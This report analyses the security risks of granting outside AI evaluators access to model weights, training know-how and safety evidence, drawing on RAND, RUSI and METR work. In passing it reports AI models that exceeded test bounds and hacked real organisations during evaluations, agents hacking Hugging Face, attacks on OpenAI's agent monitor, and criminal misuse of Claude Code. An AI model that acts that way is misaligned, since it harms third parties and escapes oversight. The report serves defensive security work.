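# The security risk of giving outside reviewers access to frontier AI material

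## Who the outside reviewers are and what they are given

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer is any person or organisation outside a developer that examines its models, records or practices for safety. Reviewers need to see material that developers otherwise keep private, and foreign intelligence services, criminals and competing firms want much of the same material.

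The clearest case is a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's filters. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights private. Customers use the model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers.

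A developer's attack surface is the set of points where someone could get protected material without permission, including laptops, passwords, network connections, buildings and people. Each reviewer who receives an account, a device or files enlarges it. The added risk depends first on who the reviewers are and what developers give them.

### Why a developer's own word does not settle the matter

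Most of what reviewers check comes from the developer's safety framework. In this published document, the developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will have in place before it releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other developers followed. The developer writes and can revise its own framework, runs the tests and interprets the results.

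In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released a model under the third of its safety levels without first defining the fourth in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. That may be a fair answer, but a reader who wanted to know whether the company had kept its promise or replaced it had to find the change in a marked-up PDF linked from the policy's history page.

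Developers' risk reports are harder to review because their conclusions rest on internal evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a survey about model use that was weak evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

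METR returned to the subject in the autumn with much more information. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's researchers worked for about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews, and read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. They found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Careful readers can spot a survey's weakness from a published report alone, but they would need to compare the report with the company's own records to find an understatement of this kind.

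Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outside evaluators to see the information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), calling it "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If Anthropic is right, METR's researchers now know things that could help Anthropic's rivals.

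### Reviewers, and others who hold access

Evaluators test models. METR measures how long and complex a task a model can complete unaided. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Irregular tests hacking ability, and SecureBio tests biological risk. Auditors check a company's claims and conduct against a standard, and other people rely on their verdict. The two terms are easy to confuse, and METR once had to clarify publicly that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was not an audit. It wrote that everything fell under a non-disclosure agreement, that it had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody had formally committed to letting the findings affect a release.

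The remaining group is government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London published with Google's support. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

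The field is small, and one reviewer may have access to several developers' material at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning text those models write before they answer. A thief who broke into METR then might have found a route to material at all four companies.

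Many other outsiders have access for reasons unrelated to checking safety. Cloud providers run the machines on which models train and operate. Contractors supply labour and services, and OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* require them to protect every system, person and process that touches confidential data. Early customers use a model before the general public can, or use one the public never gets. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes that Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos 5 model because of its cyber and biological capabilities.

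These roles can look alike on paper. OpenAI's published contract excerpts call an outside assessor a "Supplier", and its security measures use the same word for a subcontractor. Accenture, which helps businesses deploy AI, also evaluates Anthropic's models through its specialist business Faculty. A role's purpose still matters for estimating risk, because a developer that stopped using outside reviewers would still have its cloud providers, contractors and customers, and whatever exposure they bring.

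### Three levels of access

"Access" can range from a chat window to the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level covers both what a reviewer can do with the model and what the developer tells the reviewer about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where it might suit |
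|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries, read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see full internals, retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

A test of hacking skill is a typical use of AL1. The reviewer gives the model a simulated network to break into and records how far it gets, which does not require access to the model's internals. AL1 can still be risky, because developers often switch off filters for such tests or supply a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, including harmful requests from someone misusing it.

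The usual example of AL2 access is log-probabilities, the scores a language model gives to many candidates for the next piece of text before picking one. A reviewer who sees the scores as well as the pick gets a steadier measurement from fewer runs. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that an outsider can also use the scores to infer a model's size and features of its architecture.

At AL3, a reviewer might fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) to find out whether it has an ability it seems to lack. Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, but they also describe interfaces through which a reviewer can use some white-box tools without direct access to the weights. Fine-tuning through such an interface is closer to AL2 in security terms. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, as full access to weights, architecture,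 training data and development documents. They also rate the severity of each risk by type of access, but only for private evaluators and independent researchers, since they left government regulators out of their study. Because the two definitions differ, readers can't tell from the label "white-box" alone whether a copy of the weights ever leaves the developer's machines, which is the most important fact for assessing the risk of theft.

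The length of access also varies. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments they describe take more than 20 working days. More time lets a reviewer debug and rerun a test, but it also keeps accounts and connections open for longer.

### Anthropic's tiers and the METR placement

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to placing independent evaluators inside it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*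 relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR also had access to the company that autumn through the 11-week study of research speed, which is separate from this placement.

The placement is the top step of a system that Anthropic is still developing:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrowly scoped investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
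- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- METR's third tier carries similar publication rights and adds the employee-like access.

These tiers describe how much of the company a reviewer can see and how freely the reviewer can speak afterwards, whereas access levels AL1 to AL3 mainly describe how much of a model a reviewer can see. A reviewer with a risk assessor's access to Anthropic could read internal reports, follow decisions and question staff without holding a copy of any weights.

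Accounts differ on what METR may see. CNA, carrying a Reuters story, reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. UA.News lists the same three categories as material Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. Under the Reuters account, the six reviewers never learn the architecture and so cannot leak it, whereas under the UA.News account they may learn it and are trusted to keep their promise not to disclose it. The Reuters account is more direct and probably more reliable.

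### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) states that outside assessors by default get models that are ready, or nearly ready, for the public. They get deeper access, such as helpful-only models or non-public information, when an evaluation requires it. Before the release of GPT-5, this deeper access covered early versions of the model, some of OpenAI's own results, variants with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) names METR and Apollo as evaluators that have used such reasoning records since GPT-5, because the records may be the only place where a model reveals that it is underperforming on purpose.

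Some reviewers rely more on documents than on hands-on testing. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss, a model whose weights it intended to publish, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with assessors, and changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations.

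Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts treat even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. They require the assessor to take all reasonably necessary steps to protect what it receives, but don't specify those steps. The publication terms are much closer to Anthropic's first tier than to its third.

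On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended bounds of tests at UK AISI and at Irregular and acted on the public internet. It promised to review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also promised to review what it expects of testers on isolation, monitoring and the handling of credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that systems accept as proof of permission). The announcement contained no new rules on any of these subjects.

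Access at OpenAI has widened since. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Two people outside the company therefore know ways around one of its defences, unless OpenAI has since fixed them. OpenAI has also promised to bring evaluators inside the company much as Anthropic has, according to UA.News.

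### Rules that call for more reviewers

Laws and voluntary pledges are both pushing up the number of outside reviewers. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code leaves open whether that means "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", which Charnock and colleagues believe correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. In the United States, Illinois SB 315 also pushes the number of reviewers up. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary pledge, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI are to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture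 on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators inside a company should have access to.

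## What can be lost: weights, know-how and safety evidence

The protected material consists of weights, algorithmic insights and safety evidence. A standard for reviewers' access would have to treat each differently, because a stolen model, a remembered training method and a leaked test report do different kinds of harm. A developer can also lose control of a model without losing any material, if someone uses the model without permission on the developer's own servers.

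### Weights

Anyone who holds a frontier model's weight file can run the model, train it further and profit from it without doing any research, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Further training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A thief still needs enough specialised chips to run the model, so a state or a large company would gain more than a lone criminal.

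Stolen weights do not degrade, but they give the thief less of an advantage as other developers catch up. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that other developers can usually reproduce a demonstrated capability more cheaply as time passes, because chips improve, better algorithms need less computing power and know-how spreads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a rival starting two years after the theft could match the stolen model with about an eighth of the original computing power. The thief's commercial lead would then last a few years at most. The danger may last longer, since a model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability.

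A developer can't reverse a leak of its model's weights. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy it. To undo the leak, Meta would have had to find and delete every copy.

A large model's size gives its developer some protection against theft. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill a terabyte. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours, which gives the developer a chance to notice and stop the transfer.

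### Algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve a system's efficiency, performance or other desirable features. These insights may concern a model's design, the selection of its training data, the cheaper training that follows the main run, or ways to make a finished model run faster and answer better. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

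A thief who learns an insight can't run anything with it straight away, but may be able to use it to build better models for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Anyone who had stolen this method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, provided they had computing power, data and skilled engineers. A thief without those could only have sold the idea to someone who had them.

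The same study uses DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to illustrate how far know-how can make up for scarce hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The budget comparison is weak evidence because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run and left out earlier research. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

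Insights vary more than models in how long they stay useful. Some give an advantage for only weeks, until another laboratory finds the same trick or a better one, while others stay valuable for years. A court might order a rival company to stop using a trade secret, but nobody can make a person forget it. Insights also vary in how much data they contain. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas a new tuning trick may take only a few sentences to explain.

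### Safety evidence

Safety evidence consists of the test results, incident reports, logs, risk assessments and descriptions of safeguards that support a developer's safety claims. Reviewers need this class of material most often, and an attacker can use it as a guide. Hurel and colleagues note that evaluation results reveal a model's known vulnerabilities, defences and abilities, and the direction of the developer's work. A threat model, the developer's account of who might attack and how, could help an attacker choose a target.

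Much of this material loses its value once the developer fixes the weakness it describes. For example, a developer can't recall a leaked description of a weak filter, but it can replace the filter. The developer has no similar remedy for a leaked log in which a model with its safeguards switched off gives detailed, correct advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. Both the description and the log are small, often a few pages.

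The classes also overlap. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company's research speed both supported a judgement about safety and contained algorithmic insights. Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A developer therefore has to look at a document's contents, not just a title such as "risk report", to decide how to protect it.

### Use of a model that stays where it is

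An intruder who steals a reviewer's key can use a model by sending requests to it, even if the model never leaves the developer's servers. The intruder doesn't need to own the computers that run it. A former reviewer can do the same if the developer forgot to close their account.

Even a commercial AI product can be enough to commit serious crime. Hurel and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by Anthropic in August 2025, in which a criminal used the company's programming tool Claude Code to automate reconnaissance, credential theft and network intrusion, in an operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Reviewers often receive versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, so a reviewer's account could be more useful to such a criminal than a customer's.

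An intruder's use of an access key is the easiest loss to stop, because the developer can cancel the key. But the developer first has to notice the misuse, and cancelling the key doesn't repair the harm already done or recover the answers the intruder saved. Very little data has to move, because a short key is enough to get in and the answers come out as ordinary text.

Someone who uses a model for long enough can effectively steal some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. The alleged distillation abused a service that OpenAI sold openly, so it would not have required a break-in. A reviewer's account with generous query limits could be used in the same way.

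### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 attack vectors, or separate techniques by which someone could obtain insights without permission. They took 38 of them from RAND's earlier report on protecting weights. The six new ones are:

- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later smuggles out secrets
- learning from former employees
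- drawing information out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

Five of these six depend on access to people or rooms rather than on breaking into a computer. A hidden camera pointed at the right whiteboard may capture a whole insight, but it is at most one step in a theft of weights, because nobody can copy a trillion numbers by looking at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers tried to capture sensitive information by sight and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. About half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered ordinary companies rather than AI laboratories, but AI researchers also work in shared offices,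 at home and at conferences.

A developer can keep weights on a small number of servers but can't confine insights in the same way, because staff need them for their daily work. The same training method may exist as code, in a design document, in chat messages, on slides for management and in the memories of everyone who worked on it. An insight's value also doesn't determine how easily a developer can protect it. Nearly all current language models build on the transformer, which participants in the study said was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

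The catalogue rests mainly on the judgement of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten of whom took part remotely. They rated how feasible each technique would be for attackers of different strength. Most specialised in security or intelligence, and only one listed AI research as a specialism. Their ratings are good evidence of what an attacker could do, but not of how often thefts happen, and their strong concern about spies and careless talk may partly reflect their backgrounds. The catalogue has no separate entry for reviewers, who fit best under vendors with access to information, a heading that includes contractors and consultants.

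The study sets out five insight security levels. Each should stop an attacker with a given amount of money, time and skill, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; internal test models kept off the public internet |
| 2 | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need the information; exit procedures for departing staff |
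| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments; monitoring of transfers between them; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Separate encryption for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive insights |
| 5 | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, from a leading state | Isolated buildings; no remote work; nobody with access to more than one top compartment |

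A compartment is a body of information that only named people may access, so that one stolen account or one disloyal employee exposes only part of what the company knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main defence for insights. They don't tell developers which level to adopt, and their experts disagreed about whether the upper levels would be worth the lost productivity.

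Strict compartments would also make some reviews harder. METR, for example, checked Anthropic's public risk report against internal data and staff interviews. At the fifth level, a single reviewer couldn't make that comparison across several top compartments. The developer would have to admit a separate reviewer to each, make an exception, or let its own staff summarise the evidence.

### RUSI's Access-Risk Matrix

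The RAND study starts from an attacker and asks how he might obtain an insight. Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, start from the access that a developer grants to an outside evaluator and ask what might go wrong as a result. They use seven categories of risk:

- Model theft means that an attacker obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or through distillation.
- Capability reconstruction means that an attacker learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
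- Model manipulation means that an attacker alters the model, for example by removing a safeguard or adding hidden behaviour.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass means that an attacker tricks an unaltered model into ignoring its safeguards.
- Accidental exposure covers mistakes that reveal sensitive material.
- Credential compromise means that an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's passwords or keys.
- Access persistence means that access stays open after the authorised period and someone exploits it.

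Most of these categories correspond to a loss described above. Manipulation is different because it can change the developer's model without exposing any secrets. The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, which Hurel and colleagues treat as a possible result of the other risks.

Hurel and colleagues give a high rating when a type of access is a primary mechanism for the threat and an attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps an attacker but isn't the main mechanism, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. They call these ratings severity levels, but the definitions measure how much the access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Two high ratings can therefore involve very different losses.

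The table below counts the ratings for each type of access. The totals differ because Hurel and colleagues marked some combinations as not applicable.

| Type of access | High | Medium | Low | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's internals | 4 | 3 | 0 | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Reading the model's internals | 2 | 4 | 0 | Model theft, accidental exposure |
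| Training data | 2 | 3 | 1 | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 2 | Credential compromise, access persistence |
| Queries and answers | 1 | 4 | 2 | Safety bypass |
| Evaluation data and results | 1 | 3 | 2 | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and systems | 1 | 1 | 0 | Access persistence |
| Configuration, such as standing instructions to the model | 0 | 4 | 1 | None |

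Hurel and colleagues rank write access, the ability to change a model's internals, highest because an attacker could use it to tamper with the model directly. Such changes would affect everyone who used the model afterwards, whereas a jailbreak lasts only for the session. This reasoning is strongest when a reviewer can change the copy that customers use. A reviewer who fine-tunes a separate test copy can't harm customers in this way, although a thief could still take the altered copy and use it.

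Hurel and colleagues rank queries and evaluation results lowest overall. Someone who can only ask questions can't change the model and learns little about how the developer built it. Evaluation results contain neither the model nor the means to alter it. The order at the bottom of the ranking is less certain than at the top, because configuration has no high rating and Hurel and colleagues don't explain how they combined the individual ratings into an overall position. They also warn that an attacker can use apparently low-risk access for reconnaissance before a more serious attack.

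The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and consultation with experts. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and 39 experts contributed to the project as a whole, including staff of frontier developers and evaluators. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts in early 2026. Both Google, which supported the work, and evaluators have an interest in how much access developers must grant. The paper argues against blanket restrictions and for protections that fit each kind of evaluation, so it doesn't read as a case for keeping reviewers out.

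Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and expect them to change with context. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the incidents they cite did not involve outside evaluation. A developer can use the matrix to check that it has considered each risk, but it can't add up the ratings to get a probability of theft.

### A report that lists unfixed weaknesses

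Suppose a reviewer's report describes five working ways to get a public model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer hasn't yet blocked any of them. The report contains no weights or training methods. In the matrix it counts as evaluation results, which Hurel and colleagues rate medium for safety bypass and low for weaponisation.

Those ratings are too low for this document. Any customer can already query the model, and the report gives instructions that most customers lack. An attack would be significantly harder without those instructions, which is the paper's test for a high rating. A report that gave only the model's overall score on the same tests would help an attacker much less, although it would be in the same row. The risk from losing safety evidence therefore depends more on its level of detail than on the type of document.

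The risk also depends on whether an outsider can reach the weak point. Anyone with an account could try the five methods on a public model. An outsider could use the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's internal monitoring only after finding a way to reach the monitored agents.

The danger is greatest between the discovery of a weakness and its repair. The RAND catalogue includes attacks on flaws that someone has reported but the vendor hasn't fully fixed. Software companies know this problem well and have established systems for recording flaws and tracking repairs. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) call for clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and fitting them into those systems. Without such standards, a developer and a reviewer may disagree about how sensitive a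 finding is, or whether a partial repair has made it safe to share.

### A reviewer who learns the training recipe

A reviewer could learn how a developer trains its models so cheaply without ever having access to the weights. The reviewer might use the model only through ordinary queries, the lowest level of model access, and learn the training methods from documents and interviews. A developer that considered only access to the model would class this reviewer as low-risk.

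The matrix handles this case better if the developer checks the row for training data as well as the one for queries. Hurel and colleagues include training methods in the training-data row and rate it high for capability reconstruction, because they regard the methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques (ways of making a model behave as its developer intends) as the blueprint for a model.

The reviewer probably couldn't carry away the whole recipe, since nobody memorises tens of thousands of lines of code, and a rival would still have to work out many details. But the reviewer might remember which techniques worked and which failed, and knowing what failed could save a competitor months of experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not recognise some of what they know as a company secret. The same could be true of a reviewer who later joins a rival or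 advises another developer, and no access log would record the leak.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues work through a similar problem at an imaginary company. A researcher who selects training data needs to know how the efficiency of a secret recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. At the second security level, the head of the training team sends her only a summary of the relationship she asked about. At the third, someone with permission to see the recipe prepares a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques, and the company records the transfer.

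The summary is enough for the researcher because she trusts her colleagues to describe the recipe accurately. A reviewer often has to check the developer's description, and can't do that from the developer's summary alone. The reviewer may need to see the recipe itself, or have some other way to test the summary against it.

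## How people, copies, connections and sites each add exposure

When a reviewer has to see a training recipe rather than a summary of it, the developer can lend the reviewer a company laptop, send a copy, open a remote connection or set up a room where the documents stay. Each arrangement creates reviewer routes, which are paths to theft or disclosure that exist only because a reviewer has access. Every review adds people, and most also add copies, connections or sites.

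### People

An attacker first has to learn who has access, which is often easy because reviewers sign their reports. The attacker can then recruit a reviewer with money or a shared cause, coerce one with threats, or trick one into giving up a password. A recruited or coerced reviewer knows about the theft and may leave signs of it, while one who was tricked may never find out.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rate threats to remote reviews on two five-point scales, one for how capable the attacker must be and one for how much the threat depends on deliberate intent. Phishing, in which a fake message tricks an evaluator into revealing a login, scores 2 for capability and 4 for intent. A state that breaks into the evaluator's systems scores 5 on both. A rogue contractor scores 5 for intent but only 1 for capability, since the contractor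 already has access. The scores are Tlaie and Farrell's judgements and don't measure how often these threats occur.

An attacker who controls a person can get whatever that person can reach. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and that they refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename even among themselves. An attacker who recruited a METR employee on another project would still have to get past those limits.

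### Copies

Reviewers usually hold copies of test results, internal documents and transcripts of a model's answers, and seldom hold its weights. Once a file arrives, it may spread to a cloud server, a backup, an analyst's laptop and a shared folder. An attacker needs access to only one of these, and the developer's monitoring won't detect the theft because it happens on machines outside the developer's systems.

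A file shared with outside reviewers is only as safe as its least protected holder, and some holders are companies the developer never dealt with. For example, METR runs its evaluation platform on Amazon's cloud. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), an outside auditor's examination of the platform's security, assumes that Amazon's controls work and does not test them.

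Files also end up where nobody meant to put them. METR (2026) disclosed that some outputs from sensitive models had got into a database meant only for non-sensitive ones.

A copy can outlast the review it was made for. METR lists short retention periods among its protections for collaborators' data. But a developer that asks a reviewer to delete a file usually has to take the reviewer's word that no backup remains.

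### Connections

With a remote connection, the material stays on the developer's servers and the reviewer gets a credential. Attackers can target that credential, the reviewer's device (the endpoint) and all the software between the device and the servers. At METR, a researcher needs a preapproved device for most services and a phishing-resistant login. Requests to a model then pass through a private network and a program that checks a token each time. These layers make a stolen password much less useful, but METR has to configure and repair each one.

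A supplier's stolen credential can open its customers' systems. Hurel and colleagues describe a theft in August 2025 from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. The thieves stole the tokens that Drift used to log in, so they didn't have to get past each customer's own login. They copied large volumes of records and searched them for more credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud accounts. A reviewer with standing access to a developer's systems is in much the same position as Drift, though with far fewer customers.

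Some losses through a connection need no skilled attacker. Tlaie and Farrell give their lowest score on both scales to a key that someone accidentally posts publicly, because anyone who finds it can use it.

### Sites

A developer can avoid both copies and remote logins by having reviewers work on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes such a review at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked there for a total of six days, studying how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

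A review at the developer's office adds visitors to a building that the developer already guards. The visitors may see whiteboards and overhear conversations unrelated to their review. A separate inspection site adds much more exposure because it has its own building, locks and computers, and its own guards, cleaners and technicians. An attacker could bribe a technician to tamper with a reading terminal before the next session. The material also has to reach the site, which always requires a copy or a connection.

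*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an essay on giving auditors access to model weights, proposes using secure rooms like those of intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry. Visitors typically surrender their phones and belongings, the walls block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search for devices left behind. Such a room removes many ways of carrying material out, but only if its staff follow these procedures every day.

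Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site reviews because the developer keeps full control over access, but they think a general system of such reviews is not yet feasible. Governments may resist foreign inspectors for fear of espionage, and no world body like the International Atomic Energy Agency exists for AI. These objections are strong for inspections across borders but much weaker when a company invites reviewers from its own country, as OpenAI did.

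### How the number of people changes the risk

Suppose that each reviewer has the same yearly probability p of compromise, meaning that an attacker gains the person's cooperation, account or device. The chance that one reviewer gets through the year safely is 1 − p. If the risks are independent, the chance that all n reviewers do so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one compromise is the remainder:

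1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, six people (the size of METR's team inside Anthropic) give a yearly chance of about 3%. Thirty people, roughly METR's whole staff in August 2025, give about 14%. At such low probabilities, doubling the number of people nearly doubles the risk.

The chance of losing the material is the chance that a reviewer is compromised multiplied by the chance that the reviewer's access reaches the material, which can be called reach. If six reviewers can download weights and their reach is 50%, the yearly chance of losing the weights is about 1.5%. If thirty reviewers can only send queries and their reach is 1%, the chance is about 0.14%, roughly a tenth as high even though the team is five times as large.

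Reach usually matters more than the number of reviewers because it varies more. Going from six reviewers to thirty multiplies the chance of a compromise by less than five, whereas cutting reach from 50% to 1% divides the risk by fifty. METR had a small example of limited reach in 2026, when a thief took a key that a researcher had left on a personal server. The researcher had no sensitive access, and the key opened only public models.

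The number of people matters most when everyone on the team has to know the secret. A reviewer who has memorised a training method can reveal all of it, so the developer can lower the risk only by telling fewer people or by making each of them harder to compromise.

Nobody has published a reliable yearly rate at which attackers compromise AI reviewers, so comparisons between arrangements are more trustworthy than the percentages in any such estimate. The value of p also varies between reviewers. A spy who can choose between a reviewer with model weights and a reviewer with a chat window will spend more effort on the one with weights, so greater reach also tends to raise p.

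### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that each reviewer's risk is independent, but colleagues use the same make of laptop and share a login system and an administrator. METR routes its staff's logins through one central service and manages their computers together. This makes each person harder to compromise, because METR can enforce strong logins and timely updates for everyone. But it also means that an attacker could get into many accounts by compromising a single target.

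Shared systems affect how losses cluster more than how many occur on average. If each person's 0.5% yearly risk came entirely from a shared login system, the yearly chance of any compromise among six people would be 0.5% instead of 3%. But a successful attacker would get all six accounts at once and everything they could reach.

Shared systems most weaken rules that require two people to approve access. If each reviewer has an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an attacker compromises two particular reviewers in the same year is 1 in 40,000. If both approve requests through one login system that also has a 0.5% chance of compromise, the chance rises to at least 1 in 200. METR reduces this problem for certain sensitive documents by encrypting them so that only authorised devices can read them. An attacker who controls only the logins should then be unable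 to read the documents.

A reviewer that serves several developers also adds exposure, because it can hold documents that no single developer has, including its own judgement of each company's weaknesses. METR, for example, wrote a private report for each of the four companies in its frontier risk report. It also names Amazon as a past partner in pilot risk assessments, and xAI has given it access to models.

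Suppose a reviewer has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If four developers use four separate reviewers, there is nearly an 8% chance that at least one developer's material is exposed, and almost no chance that all four developers' material is. If they share one reviewer, the chance of any breach falls to 2%, but that breach may expose all four. The expected number of exposed developers is the same either way. A shared reviewer is a more attractive target, which raises the 2%, though four clients can pay for better security than one. Which effect is larger depends on whether the reviewer keeps each client's material separate and spends the extra money on protecting it.

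One mistake at Irregular, a shared reviewer, affected three developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular had left an internet connection open during hacking tests for which the developers had switched off safeguards. In one test, the name of a fictional target matched a real website's address. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

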